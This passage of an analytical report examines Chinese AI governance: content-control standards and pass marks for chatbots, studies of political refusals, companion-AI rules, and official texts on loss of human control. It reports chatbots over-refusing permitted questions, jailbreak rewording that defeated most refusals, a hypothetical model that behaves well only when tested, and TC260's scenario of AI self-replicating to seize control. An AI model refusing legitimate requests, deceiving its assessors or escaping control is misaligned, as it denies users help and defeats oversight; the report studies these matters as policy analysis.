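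In question 99, on security matters that involve foreign countries, the Study Press guide tells officials to crack down on infiltration and subversion by hostile forces and to do their utmost to protect the Party's leadership and ruling status. The answer on AI supervision, two questions earlier, does not use this language. The omission seems deliberate, which suggests that the compilers did not regard AI supervision as a defence of Party rule, at least in a text for ordinary officials.

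AI's place in the security system was still unsettled at that point. Question 95 lists sixteen fields of national security, from politics to biology, and omits AI, although the list is open-ended. Yet Question 97 calls AI safety an important part of the national security system. The government's May 2025 white paper resolved this by adding AI to the list by name.

### A turn to safety or more content control

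Within weeks, foreign analysts drew opposite conclusions from the decision. Matt Sheehan, in a thread that Bit Wise quotes, called the safety sentence "the clearest indication we've seen" that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, bases its reading on the plenum's placement of AI beside biosecurity and natural disasters. It also notes that the Party's translators chose the English word "safety", where earlier official translations had used "security".

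China Media Project took a similar view in September 2024, a year before it accused Western readers of imagining a convergence on AI safety. Its researcher Alex Colville wrote that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda" and traced the idea of a supervision system to Xi's October 2023 initiative. If he is right about that origin, the phrase began in a text for foreign governments, and the plenum turned it into a domestic order.

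Hutong Research concluded instead that Beijing still saw AI "from a content-centric lens". Its analysts argue that the CAC had successfully regulated what people post for years, and that officials extended the same methods to recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then chatbots. They say unpredictable output worries leaders because its political consequences are easy to imagine, and that leaders want to stop AI from creating a channel for information and wealth outside the Party's own channels.

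Hutong bases its argument on the culture chapter (chapter 10) and leaves out the safety sentence in chapter 13, while readings that see a turn toward safety give the culture chapter little weight. The Central Committee adopted both on the same day, so evidence that it cared about one concern doesn't show that it didn't care about the other. Hutong is right about chapter 10, but chapter 13 contradicts its conclusion about AI governance as a whole, because that chapter isn't about content.

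The translation is weaker evidence than Concordia suggests, because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". The English version of the study guide published by CSIS uses "safety" in the heading of question 97 and "security" in the answer. A remark by Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of Xi's three deputies in the drafting group, is more helpful. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that AI needs safety measures as a car needs brakes, and he called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a danger that is both likely and large. His foreign audience weakens this evidence, but he was describing a technology that moves too fast and did not complain about what chatbots say.

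According to Sheehan and Concordia, China's leaders worry about what AI could do to the public, while Hutong thinks they worry about what people will read. None of them, even those who see the most concern for safety, finds a claim that AI might escape human control and bring down the Party.

### From one sentence to several agencies

The Central Committee did not name a ministry to set up the AI safety supervision system. Officials have since worked through existing bodies, whose powers vary considerably.

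| Measure | Who is in charge | What they can do | Harm at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of generative AI services, since 2023 | CAC and its provincial offices | Test a model before its public launch and refuse to register it | Forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial violations |
| National emergency response plan, February 2025 | State Council, under the Central Committee | Direct ministries and provinces during an emergency | Sudden events that endanger the public |
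| Politburo study session, April 2025 | The Politburo, led by Xi | Set a line for ministries to follow | "Unprecedented" risks, without examples |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | CAC as coordinator, with the industry and public security ministries | Monitor, assess and supervise AI risks, with no penalties specific to AI | Risks from AI in general |
| Party proposals of October 2025 for the 15th Five-Year Plan | State Council and its ministries | Draft laws, policies and ethical rules | Threats to national security in "emerging fields" |

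The emergency plan was the first measure to follow the plenum. The Central Committee and the State Council issued it jointly, and it added AI safety to the state's crisis preparations, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This is consistent with task 51, which groups AI with disasters and accidents. An emergency plan sets out who should respond when something goes wrong, but it is of little use for deciding whether a company should release a model.

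On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, members hear from an expert and Xi sets out his conclusions. Most of what he asked for concerned industry, and the headline of the official report, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, stresses self-reliance and practical applications. But Xi also described the risks as unprecedented and called for systems of "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". According to an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, this is more specific than the plenum's wording and possibly goes further on safety than anything Xi had said before.

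The origin of those words is uncertain. ChinaTalk thinks they echo papers that a new Chinese AI safety body handed out at the Paris AI summit in February. If so, specialists' language reached a speech by Xi within about ten weeks. But Party officials already used the sequence of monitoring, warning and response for every kind of danger. The study guide's answer on national security as a whole calls on them to connect monitoring, analysis, warning and handling of risks, so that they stop reacting after the event. Xi may have been applying a standard procedure for floods and epidemics to a new subject. Either way, the sequence assumes that people will see a danger coming and still be able to act.

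The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress turned some of this into legislation in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen the monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks. The article covers both promotion and supervision but imposes no duty on companies, so a regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous model would need to rely on another provision.

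The same amendment added a clause that places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and the holistic national security concept. The clause establishes who leads the work but contains no statement that AI endangers the leader or the Party. Its presence in the same law as the AI provision therefore does not show that the law links AI to regime security.

The October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan spread AI over several chapters, much as the plenum had done. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* translates the technology passages, in which the Central Committee places AI under "Digital China" and calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and more computing power. In the same section, the Committee calls for better AI governance through laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, the instruments Xi had listed in April. In the security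 chapter, it names AI with data, biology, the deep sea and other emerging fields in which China must build up its capacity to protect national security.

The culture chapter of the Chinese text in People's Daily repeats, almost word for word, the 2024 order to manage news propaganda and online opinion together, but it omits the sentence on generative AI that followed. Generative AI may have become too ordinary to need its own mention, or the drafters may have thought that the passage on AI governance covered it. One omission is not enough to show that leaders had stopped worrying about what chatbots say.

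The final plan keeps the plenum's structure. In the bilingual text of *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, Part 14 combines national security with a "higher-level Safe China" and has four chapters: the national security system, economic security, public safety and social governance. AI does not appear in any of the chapter titles.

Leaders pursued the concerns of the culture chapter separately. In November 2025 the Politburo held another study session, this time on the internet, and the headline of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) repeats the plenum's phrase about a lasting mechanism for the online ecosystem. In a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that Xi still worries about the Party's grip on online discussion but seems to see AI as more of a help to that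 grip than a threat. This is an outside reading of one speech on one subject, but it suggests that Xi did not cast AI as the main danger when the Party's control over opinion was the explicit topic.

### No single regulator, and a law that keeps receding

Concordia AI reports that the State Council listed an AI law as "under preparation" in May 2024. By July, an official of the legislature had signalled that work would be slow and piecemeal, relying on existing rules and minor legislation. China Media Project explains that regulators call this method "small incisions" (小切口) and prefer it to a comprehensive European-style act because they can revise narrow rules quickly. The Cybersecurity Law amendment is consistent with this approach, and China still had no general AI law when the amendment took effect.

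The plenum's sentence on AI safety had also not produced a national AI regulator. At the start of 2025 China did not even have a national AI safety institute, the kind of government body Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. Beijing and Shanghai had opened municipal laboratories in 2024, but Concordia AI had heard nothing more about the Shanghai one. The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose papers circulated in Paris, followed in February 2025. It links existing universities and institutes, which can test models and speak for China at international meetings but cannot order companies to do anything.

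That leaves the CAC with the strongest powers. Before a company offers a chatbot or image generator to the public, it must give the CAC access to the model and get approval from both the provincial and national offices. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Approval depends on tests that mainly cover political content, discrimination and commercial violations. Officials could add tests for dangerous capabilities without a new law, since the regulator already has access to each model before release.

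## Political limits on what Chinese AI models may say

The CAC has examined chatbots before launch since 2023. In July 2023, it and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy and patriotism. The article also bans content that incites people to subvert state power (国家政权) or overthrow the socialist system. The 2025 white paper puts state power and the political system at the core of political security, so an AI company has to show that its product respects political security before offering it to the public.

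Besides subversion, the ban covers harming the nation's image, inciting separatism and undermining social stability, according to clauses quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study by Pan and Xu in PNAS Nexus. Pan and Xu see the regulation as an extension of China's existing censorship of social media, in which companies remove posts and the CAC watches the companies. Under Article 17, providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 21 makes violators subject to penalties under existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

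The CAC's April 2023 first draft was much stricter. It required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Scholars published objections, and Baidu, which had just released its Ernie Bot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The agencies relaxed many of the requirements, but the final version contains the political bans. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI scholar, wrote an analysis of the change with a title taken from a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

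### From a ban to a pass mark

Engineers can't measure "core socialist values" directly, so TC260 broke the ban down into things they can count. It first did this in TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that Georgetown's CSET has translated. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

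The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so no law requires companies to follow it. But according to its introduction, it supports registration, and a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the CAC in some other way. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so often.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight violations of core socialist values, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The next three cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, and seven violations of other people's rights. The last covers two risks concerning inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

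Checks begin with the training data. Before collecting material from a website or other source, a company examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. The company then filters the remaining material using keywords, human readers and classifiers (software that sorts material into categories). Assessors inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. They also use software to check at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

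The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies must update it weekly. The category minimums add up to only 2,500, so companies choose most of the entries themselves, and a company that fears a fine has reason to include a broad range of terms.

Companies also build three banks of questions and update them every month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each values or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training its model to refuse every question about China.

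Finally, assessors draw random questions from the banks and grade the responses. In the main test, they grade the model's output before any outside filter alters it. The 90 percent threshold for safe answers is in the body of the standard. The sample sizes and the thresholds for refusals are in an appendix "for reference", which describes how an assessor might check compliance.

### Failing by one refusal

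A hypothetical model might score as follows.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 907 (90.7%) | Pass |
| Safe answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 912 (91.2%) | Pass |
| Refusals where it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | 286 (95.3%) | Pass |
| Refusals where it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | 16 (5.3%) | Fail |

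A model has to meet every threshold, so this one fails because it needlessly refused 16 questions, one more than the limit. The developers now have to get it to answer more questions about subjects such as the history of the Long March, but they have almost no room to do so. If the model also stops making two of its 286 correct refusals, it drops below 95 percent and fails the other test.

The pass marks also give every risk the same weight, so on paper a model could fail every question about inciting subversion, the subject that Party doctrine ranks first, and still meet the standard if it handled all other questions correctly. If the company put the minimum of 50 subversion questions in a main bank of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model would score about 97.5 percent. In the refusal bank the minimum is 20 out of 500, so a sample of 300 would contain about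 12. The model would refuse the other 288, or 96 percent, and pass that test too.

The CAC would probably not approve such a model. Singer and Sheehan report that the agency's specialised teams audit companies and focus strongly on politically sensitive questions. But the auditors look for a high rate of suitable answers, and officials evidently accept that a model will sometimes give an unsuitable one.

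The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and by November 2025 the total had reached 611, along with 306 apps, according to the think tank CEIAS. Singer and Sheehan take the faster pace up to 2024 as a sign that China is more confident in its ability to control what models generate. It may also just mean that more companies applied.

### What researchers have measured

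Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

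Besides the refusals, one Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than regulation. If Chinese-language training data were the whole cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model whose version predated the Interim Measures, refused least, which is consistent with the regulation having an effect. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, which may also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

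The rates are also dated. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and seven of the nine models are from that year.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer systems with a design that better isolates politics. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each had three versions, which differed only in whether the named cities and government were Chinese, foreign or fictional. In English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in fictional places. Kimi, for instance, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined the Chinese version and directed the user to official channels.

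In the same experiment, the Chinese models refused 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion and 60 percent of those that would bring people together. Even when the requests supported the government, refusals rose from 24 to 54 percent. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. The models showed a similar pattern, but they also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. In a separate test, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising about 95 percent of the time, so they could make the distinction but did not apply it when deciding what to refuse.

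When Liu and colleagues repeated the requests in Chinese, the models gave evasive answers 23 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in English. A count of refusals alone would miss these answers, which can be mistaken for help.

None of this shows that a developer deliberately trained a model to refuse. Liu and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish between. Developers may make their models refuse too much because the rules are vague and mistakes have serious consequences, training against other harms may have made the models avoid anything that looks sensitive, or the training data may reflect the state's view. A refusal may also not be political. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that some apparent refusals were responses stating that the model had no information about the person.

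American models are useful for comparison because no Chinese regulator approves them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. Training data is a plausible reason for the difference between languages. If so, some of the caution in Chinese models would probably remain even if the CAC abolished its tests. But the gap between Chinese and American models is large in both refusal studies, and I think regulation is the most likely reason for much of it, because the Interim Measures require this kind of restraint and the CAC checks for it.

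### A disloyal answer as a defect

If a registered chatbot says, without being tricked by the user, that the Party should give up power, the answer is a content failure, however serious its subject. The company has not lost control as long as it can still block the phrase and retrain the model.

Chinese regulators also appear to treat subversive chatbot output as a kind of malfunction. Under the standard, companies are to deal promptly with any safety problem they find after launch and retrain the model on better examples. CSET's translators mostly rendered 安全 as "safety" because they think the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems and less about sabotage.

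Enforcement has taken the same approach. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to its public report on the results in Beijing, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for what its software could collect from the web. Other companies, including 360, improved the filters that block political and pornographic content. The regulator attributed the problems to data and filters, which are the company's responsibility. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests that a model had acted against anyone.

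Models also refuse questions they should answer. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect that the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. Officials are very unlikely to have wanted this refusal, and the standard lists China's geography among the subjects a model should discuss. The refusal was as unintended as a disloyal answer would be, but it looks like loyalty. If officials saw unintended behaviour itself as the danger, they would have to worry about both. Their tests do penalise both, as two kinds of product error.

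If a model gave approved answers whenever it detected a test but disloyal ones to the public, and kept doing so after retraining, its developers would have a problem controlling it. The standard tells companies to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, but backdoors are usually planted by a person. The standard's 31 risks do not include a model deceiving its assessors of its own accord.

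### Rules for artificial companions

In 2026 regulators turned to chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures for "human-like" AI services on 10 April, effective 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The other agencies include the Ministry of Public Security and the National Development and Reform Commission. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among children and older people.

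The political limits also apply to human-like AI services. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that the draft rules barred providers from generating or spreading content that endangers national security. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens among the aims of the final measures.

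The more original provisions protect users from harmful relationships with AI companions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 13 requires providers to spot risks to users promptly and take emergency steps, and Article 19 requires them to give users a convenient way to leave. These rules extend regulation beyond individual sentences, because a companion could harm a lonely person over several months without saying anything forbidden.

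In the terms used for other official texts, the threat source is a badly designed or badly run service, and the main protected object is the user. The exit in Article 19 lets a person end a conversation, but it does not provide a way to shut down a system that resists its operators. Neither article mentions the Party.

### From answers to actions

China has several years of practice at making models say what the state wants, and some of that experience should help it control autonomous systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself, such as running software or moving money. The CAC already has a register of services, access to models before release and staff who have audited companies. Companies are used to retesting models after major updates and can intervene while a service is running. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history,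 which requires controls outside the model.

The tests carry over much less well to autonomous systems, because a 90 percent pass mark suits speech better than action. A bad answer reaches one person, and the company can fix the model before it does much harm. An autonomous system may take many steps, some of which can't be undone. If each step had an independent 90 percent chance of being acceptable, the system would make at least one error in about 65 percent of ten-step tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The standard's questions probe risky subjects, so a model's everyday error rate should be lower than its test score implies. Even so, a regulator would need a much higher pass mark for actions than for answers.

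Assessors would also have to examine how a model acts, because reading its answers reveals little about what it would do with a password and an internet connection. The standard covers AI used for automatic control, such as running machinery, but the risks it lists for such uses are inaccurate or unhelpful content. IAPP notes that China's earlier AI rules gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents, and regulators have since begun to address agents separately.

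Liu and colleagues' results on evasion are another reason for doubt. They rewrote requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English, allowing up to 64 attempts for each, and eventually got help with 74.5 percent of them. The figure is preliminary and concerns misuse, since it measures how well a model resists a determined user. But it shows that a model can refuse very often and still be easy to get around. Censors can tolerate this because a barrier that stops most people most of the time keeps forbidden ideas from spreading widely, but a safeguard that works most of the time isn't enough for a system that could do serious damage in a single run.

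Operators can also switch off only the copies they run. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Liu and colleagues point out that every copy keeps the restrictions trained into the weights, but not those applied on the company's own servers. A downloaded model may therefore still refuse to discuss Tiananmen on a computer in Brazil, where the company that made it cannot shut it down.

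## Loss of human control in Chinese official texts

TC260, the committee behind the chatbot tests, has also warned that AI might one day try to take control away from people. Xi has not gone that far, but he has told an international audience that AI must always stay under human control. When Chinese officials say whom a loss of control would endanger, they name humanity, but they blame dangers to a country's political system on people who use AI as a weapon.

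### The last of 26 risks

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as opaque reasoning and poisoned training data, and those that come from using it. The last of the 26 risks it lists is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", which is grouped under "ethical risks" with discrimination and changes in how people think about employment, fertility and education.

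The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) describes a risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication" and becoming self-aware. The AI might then seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". In China Media Project's more cautious translation of the Chinese text, such a development "is not ruled out", and the AI would "compete with humans for control".

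Extra resources and copies make a system hard to stop. A system with its own supply of computing power could keep running after its operators cut it off, and a copy on another machine would survive the deletion of the original. A system doesn't need self-awareness to acquire resources or copy itself, though the text lists all three in one sequence.

The passage meets half of the test for a threat to the regime, since the AI system itself is the source of the threat. It does not meet the other half, because it describes only "humans" as losing control. The phrase "loss of control" also appears earlier in the list, where it refers to AI in fields such as finance, energy and transport going wrong after improper use or an outside attack. Such failures endanger users' safety and property, as well as economic and social stability.

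China Media Project calls the control-seizing scenario a "final flourish" on a list that many experts elsewhere would recognise. The scenario may come last only because the drafters put present risks before distant ones. The countermeasures are better evidence of how seriously they took it. TC260 pairs each group of application risks with technical measures, and it lists two for ethical risks, the group that includes this scenario. Only one of these might help against an AI that seeks power, a recommendation that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and public safety have emergency controls. The other is for developers to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination.

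Other parts of the document give more useful advice. Developers should be able to restore earlier versions of commercial products and should devise reliable "alignment algorithms", methods of making a model act on the values people intend. Organisations in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. TC260 also wants a register of AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity.

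A power company that followed all this could run its grid by hand if its AI failed. It would still have no way to deal with a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, which is the scenario in the warning.

### Who suffers from cognitive warfare

TC260 lists "cognitive" risks, including cognitive warfare, directly before the ethical ones. It says people can use AI to make and spread fake news, images and videos, and that social media bots can gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power", meaning influence over what the public talks about and in what terms. The table compares this passage with three others from the 2024 text.

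| Risk | Threat source | Protected object | Main technical countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that seeks control | The AI system | Humans | Emergency controls in key sectors |
| Cognitive warfare | People who spread fakes and run bots | Other countries' sovereignty, social systems and social order; public values | Better tools to detect AI-generated content |
| Unsafe content | AI-generated material, harmful user requests | Citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security | Protection against tampering with the model |
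| Failure of AI in key industries | Model errors, improper use, outside attackers | Users' safety and property, economic and social stability | Limits on what the service may do |

The references to ideology and social systems come closest to the Party's concerns, because the socialist system is part of the core of political security. Both references are about what people read and believe. An AI that acts on its own appears only in the top row, which doesn't mention the state or its political system.

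The cognitive warfare passage refers to the sovereignty of "other countries", so it reads as a rule for all states rather than a complaint about attacks on China. That wording suits a document meant to implement a diplomatic initiative.

### From last risk to first principle

The second version, from September 2025, gives loss of control more prominence. It adds a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, as well as an appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that the appendix puts human control first. At critical stages, people should "retain the final decision-making authority". The corresponding countermeasure is the circuit breakers for "extreme situations", which address AI that does not respond to human control far more directly than anything in the first version.

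The drafters also now classify risks as inherent, application or derivative. Derivative risks are the indirect effects of AI on society and the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists among them job losses, data centres' electricity use, students losing creativity by relying on AI and, at the extreme, AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. Geopolitechs attributes the same three types to the first version, but the text of that version has only two.

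SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes another new element, a scale of five risk levels from "low" to "extremely serious". Assessors are to grade a risk by where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Intelligence matters most for loss of control, because it gives regulators a reason to examine a very capable system even if few people use it.

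Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, considers the coverage of extreme risks one of the most important updates in the framework's second version. He writes that the framework brought "existential risks" into policy. His examples are people who use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, so he groups misuse with loss of control.

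China Daily (2025) reports on a commentary on the CAC's website by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Wang called the move from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control a "major leap", and wrote that the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

Wang Yingchun's list comes closest of these texts to connecting loss of control with the regime, because Chinese doctrine counts Party rule as part of national security. But he was describing the purpose of the whole framework, which also covers forbidden content, terrorism and cyberattacks. He did not write that an uncontrolled AI would threaten national security in particular. His commentary is also a signed article by a researcher, and the regulator's decision to publish it does not make his list official policy.

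### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

The leadership uses a shorter formula, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). For years senior officials seem to have used the phrase mainly to refer to secure supply, but it has since come to refer more to how the systems themselves behave.

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is the clearest early sign of concern about losing human control of AI. In it, he called for continuous improvement in the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Controllability here evidently means a quality of the technology rather than where its chips are made, because Xi listed it with fairness, which does not depend on a chip's origin. The initiative also adopted the expert committee's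 call to keep AI under human control at all times.

Xi presented the initiative to other governments, but he also repeated the formula at home, most prominently to the Politburo in April 2025. In August 2026 People's Daily quoted that instruction and cited rules for recommendation algorithms and mandatory labels on AI-generated content as examples of how officials had carried it out. Both measures concern what people see on a screen, and the newspaper did not mention the framework's circuit breakers. This suggests that the newspaper's use of "controllable" still covered the regulation of companies at least as much as the ability to stop a machine.

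### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his fullest public statement on the subject. The second of his four proposals is about risk. In the official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he calls for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control".

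He mentions misuse and human control separately, so he must mean more than keeping AI away from criminals. Near the end, he returns to the subject and asks governments to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" (防范失控).

The Chinese term 失控 is less exact than the English suggests. Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes two meanings: a thing may fail to run according to its rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. A lift that stops between floors is out of control only in the first sense, since an engineer can still repair it. Xi does not say which meaning he intends, but his earlier demand that AI always remain under human control fits the second better.

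Xi also asks officials to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" that AI may trigger. The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, uses 内生和衍生风险, which is closer to "intrinsic and derivative risks." Xi does not define either term, but he was probably drawing on TC260's scheme. The terms match two of the three types in the second framework, and his warning against abuse and malicious use covers much of the third, application risks.

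TC260 classes AI that escapes human control as a derivative risk, in the same group as unemployment. Its "intrinsic" risks are technical weaknesses such as bias, leaked data and reasoning that nobody can explain, although a newcomer might expect the term to cover a machine that develops aims of its own. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis because of bad training data would be an intrinsic risk. If hospitals relied on the model for so long that doctors lost the skill to notice its mistakes, that would be a derivative risk.

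The full formula appears later, when Xi describes China's own policy. He says China is improving its laws and ethical principles to make AI safe, reliable and controllable, so that this "fine steed" runs both fast and steadily. The translators wrote "safe, secure and controllable", which drops "reliable" and translates 安全 as both "safe" and "secure". They also changed the previous sentence, where Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), to say that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This makes the safety commitment sound stronger in English than in Chinese.

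Throughout the speech, Xi seeks to protect humanity, the common security of all countries and the variety of the world's cultures. He says AI should not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". A government worried about foreign chatbots could use that sentence to defend its own ideology, but the danger Xi describes comes from how people develop and apply AI. He does not mention the Party or its hold on power, though doing so in front of foreign guests would have been strange.

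### China at the United Nations and in Shanghai

Chinese diplomats have similarly asked for caution with military AI at the United Nations. According to ChinaTechNews (2026), they want to prevent strategic miscalculation and arms races. Leaders might misread a rival's intentions, for example, because an AI system misled them or left them too little time to think. People would still make the decision in that case, so it would not be loss of control in the strict sense, though an automated weapon ignoring an order to stop would be.

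China's main achievement at the UN concerns access to AI rather than its dangers. The General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-backed resolution on helping countries build their AI skills. The 2024 framework goes further and supports a new institution for AI governance within the UN, with more influence for developing countries.

Meanwhile, China has founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Sing Tao Headline (2026), a Hong Kong news site, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among them. When the organisation was still being planned, Geopolitechs expected it to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's main body for working with other countries on AI safety. If that happens, China's foreign partners on safety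 will deal with an organisation that was also founded to spread the technology.

### Agents that must ask first

AI agents make human control a more practical question because they act as well as answer. Geopolitechs lists the development of chatbots into agents as one reason for the second framework. ChinaTechNews reports that by September 2026 the government was turning its principles on human control into rules for agents, so that users would keep the power to decide what an agent does. The report is short and unsigned, so it is better evidence of the direction of policy than of what the rules require.

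Such a rule might require an agent planning a holiday to ask before it pays for the flights. That would prevent many expensive mistakes and address loss of control more directly than the content tests do. But the rule works only if the agent obeys it, so the user also needs a way to withdraw the agent's access or shut it down. The threat source here is a poorly designed or disobedient agent, and the protected object is the user's authority over it.

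Meanwhile, officials are giving agents more to do. In the same August article, People's Daily praised an agent that watches for floods in Shenzhen's Longgang district, partly for its independence. After a red rainstorm alert on 18 June 2026, the agent monitored drains, rivers and low-lying streets on its own until the alert ended. It analysed 243,000 camera images and issued more than 1,500 warnings. The agent only issues warnings and leaves the decisions to people, which may be why nobody needed to explain how they would stop it.

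### Beijing's answer to Western warnings

In September 2026, American AI leaders were warning about the systems they were building. China dismissed US warnings about the dangers of AI as "fearmongering", according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. The newspaper does not attribute that word to a named official. It also reports that when journalists asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, whether China's AI industry posed a threat to the United States, he replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI.

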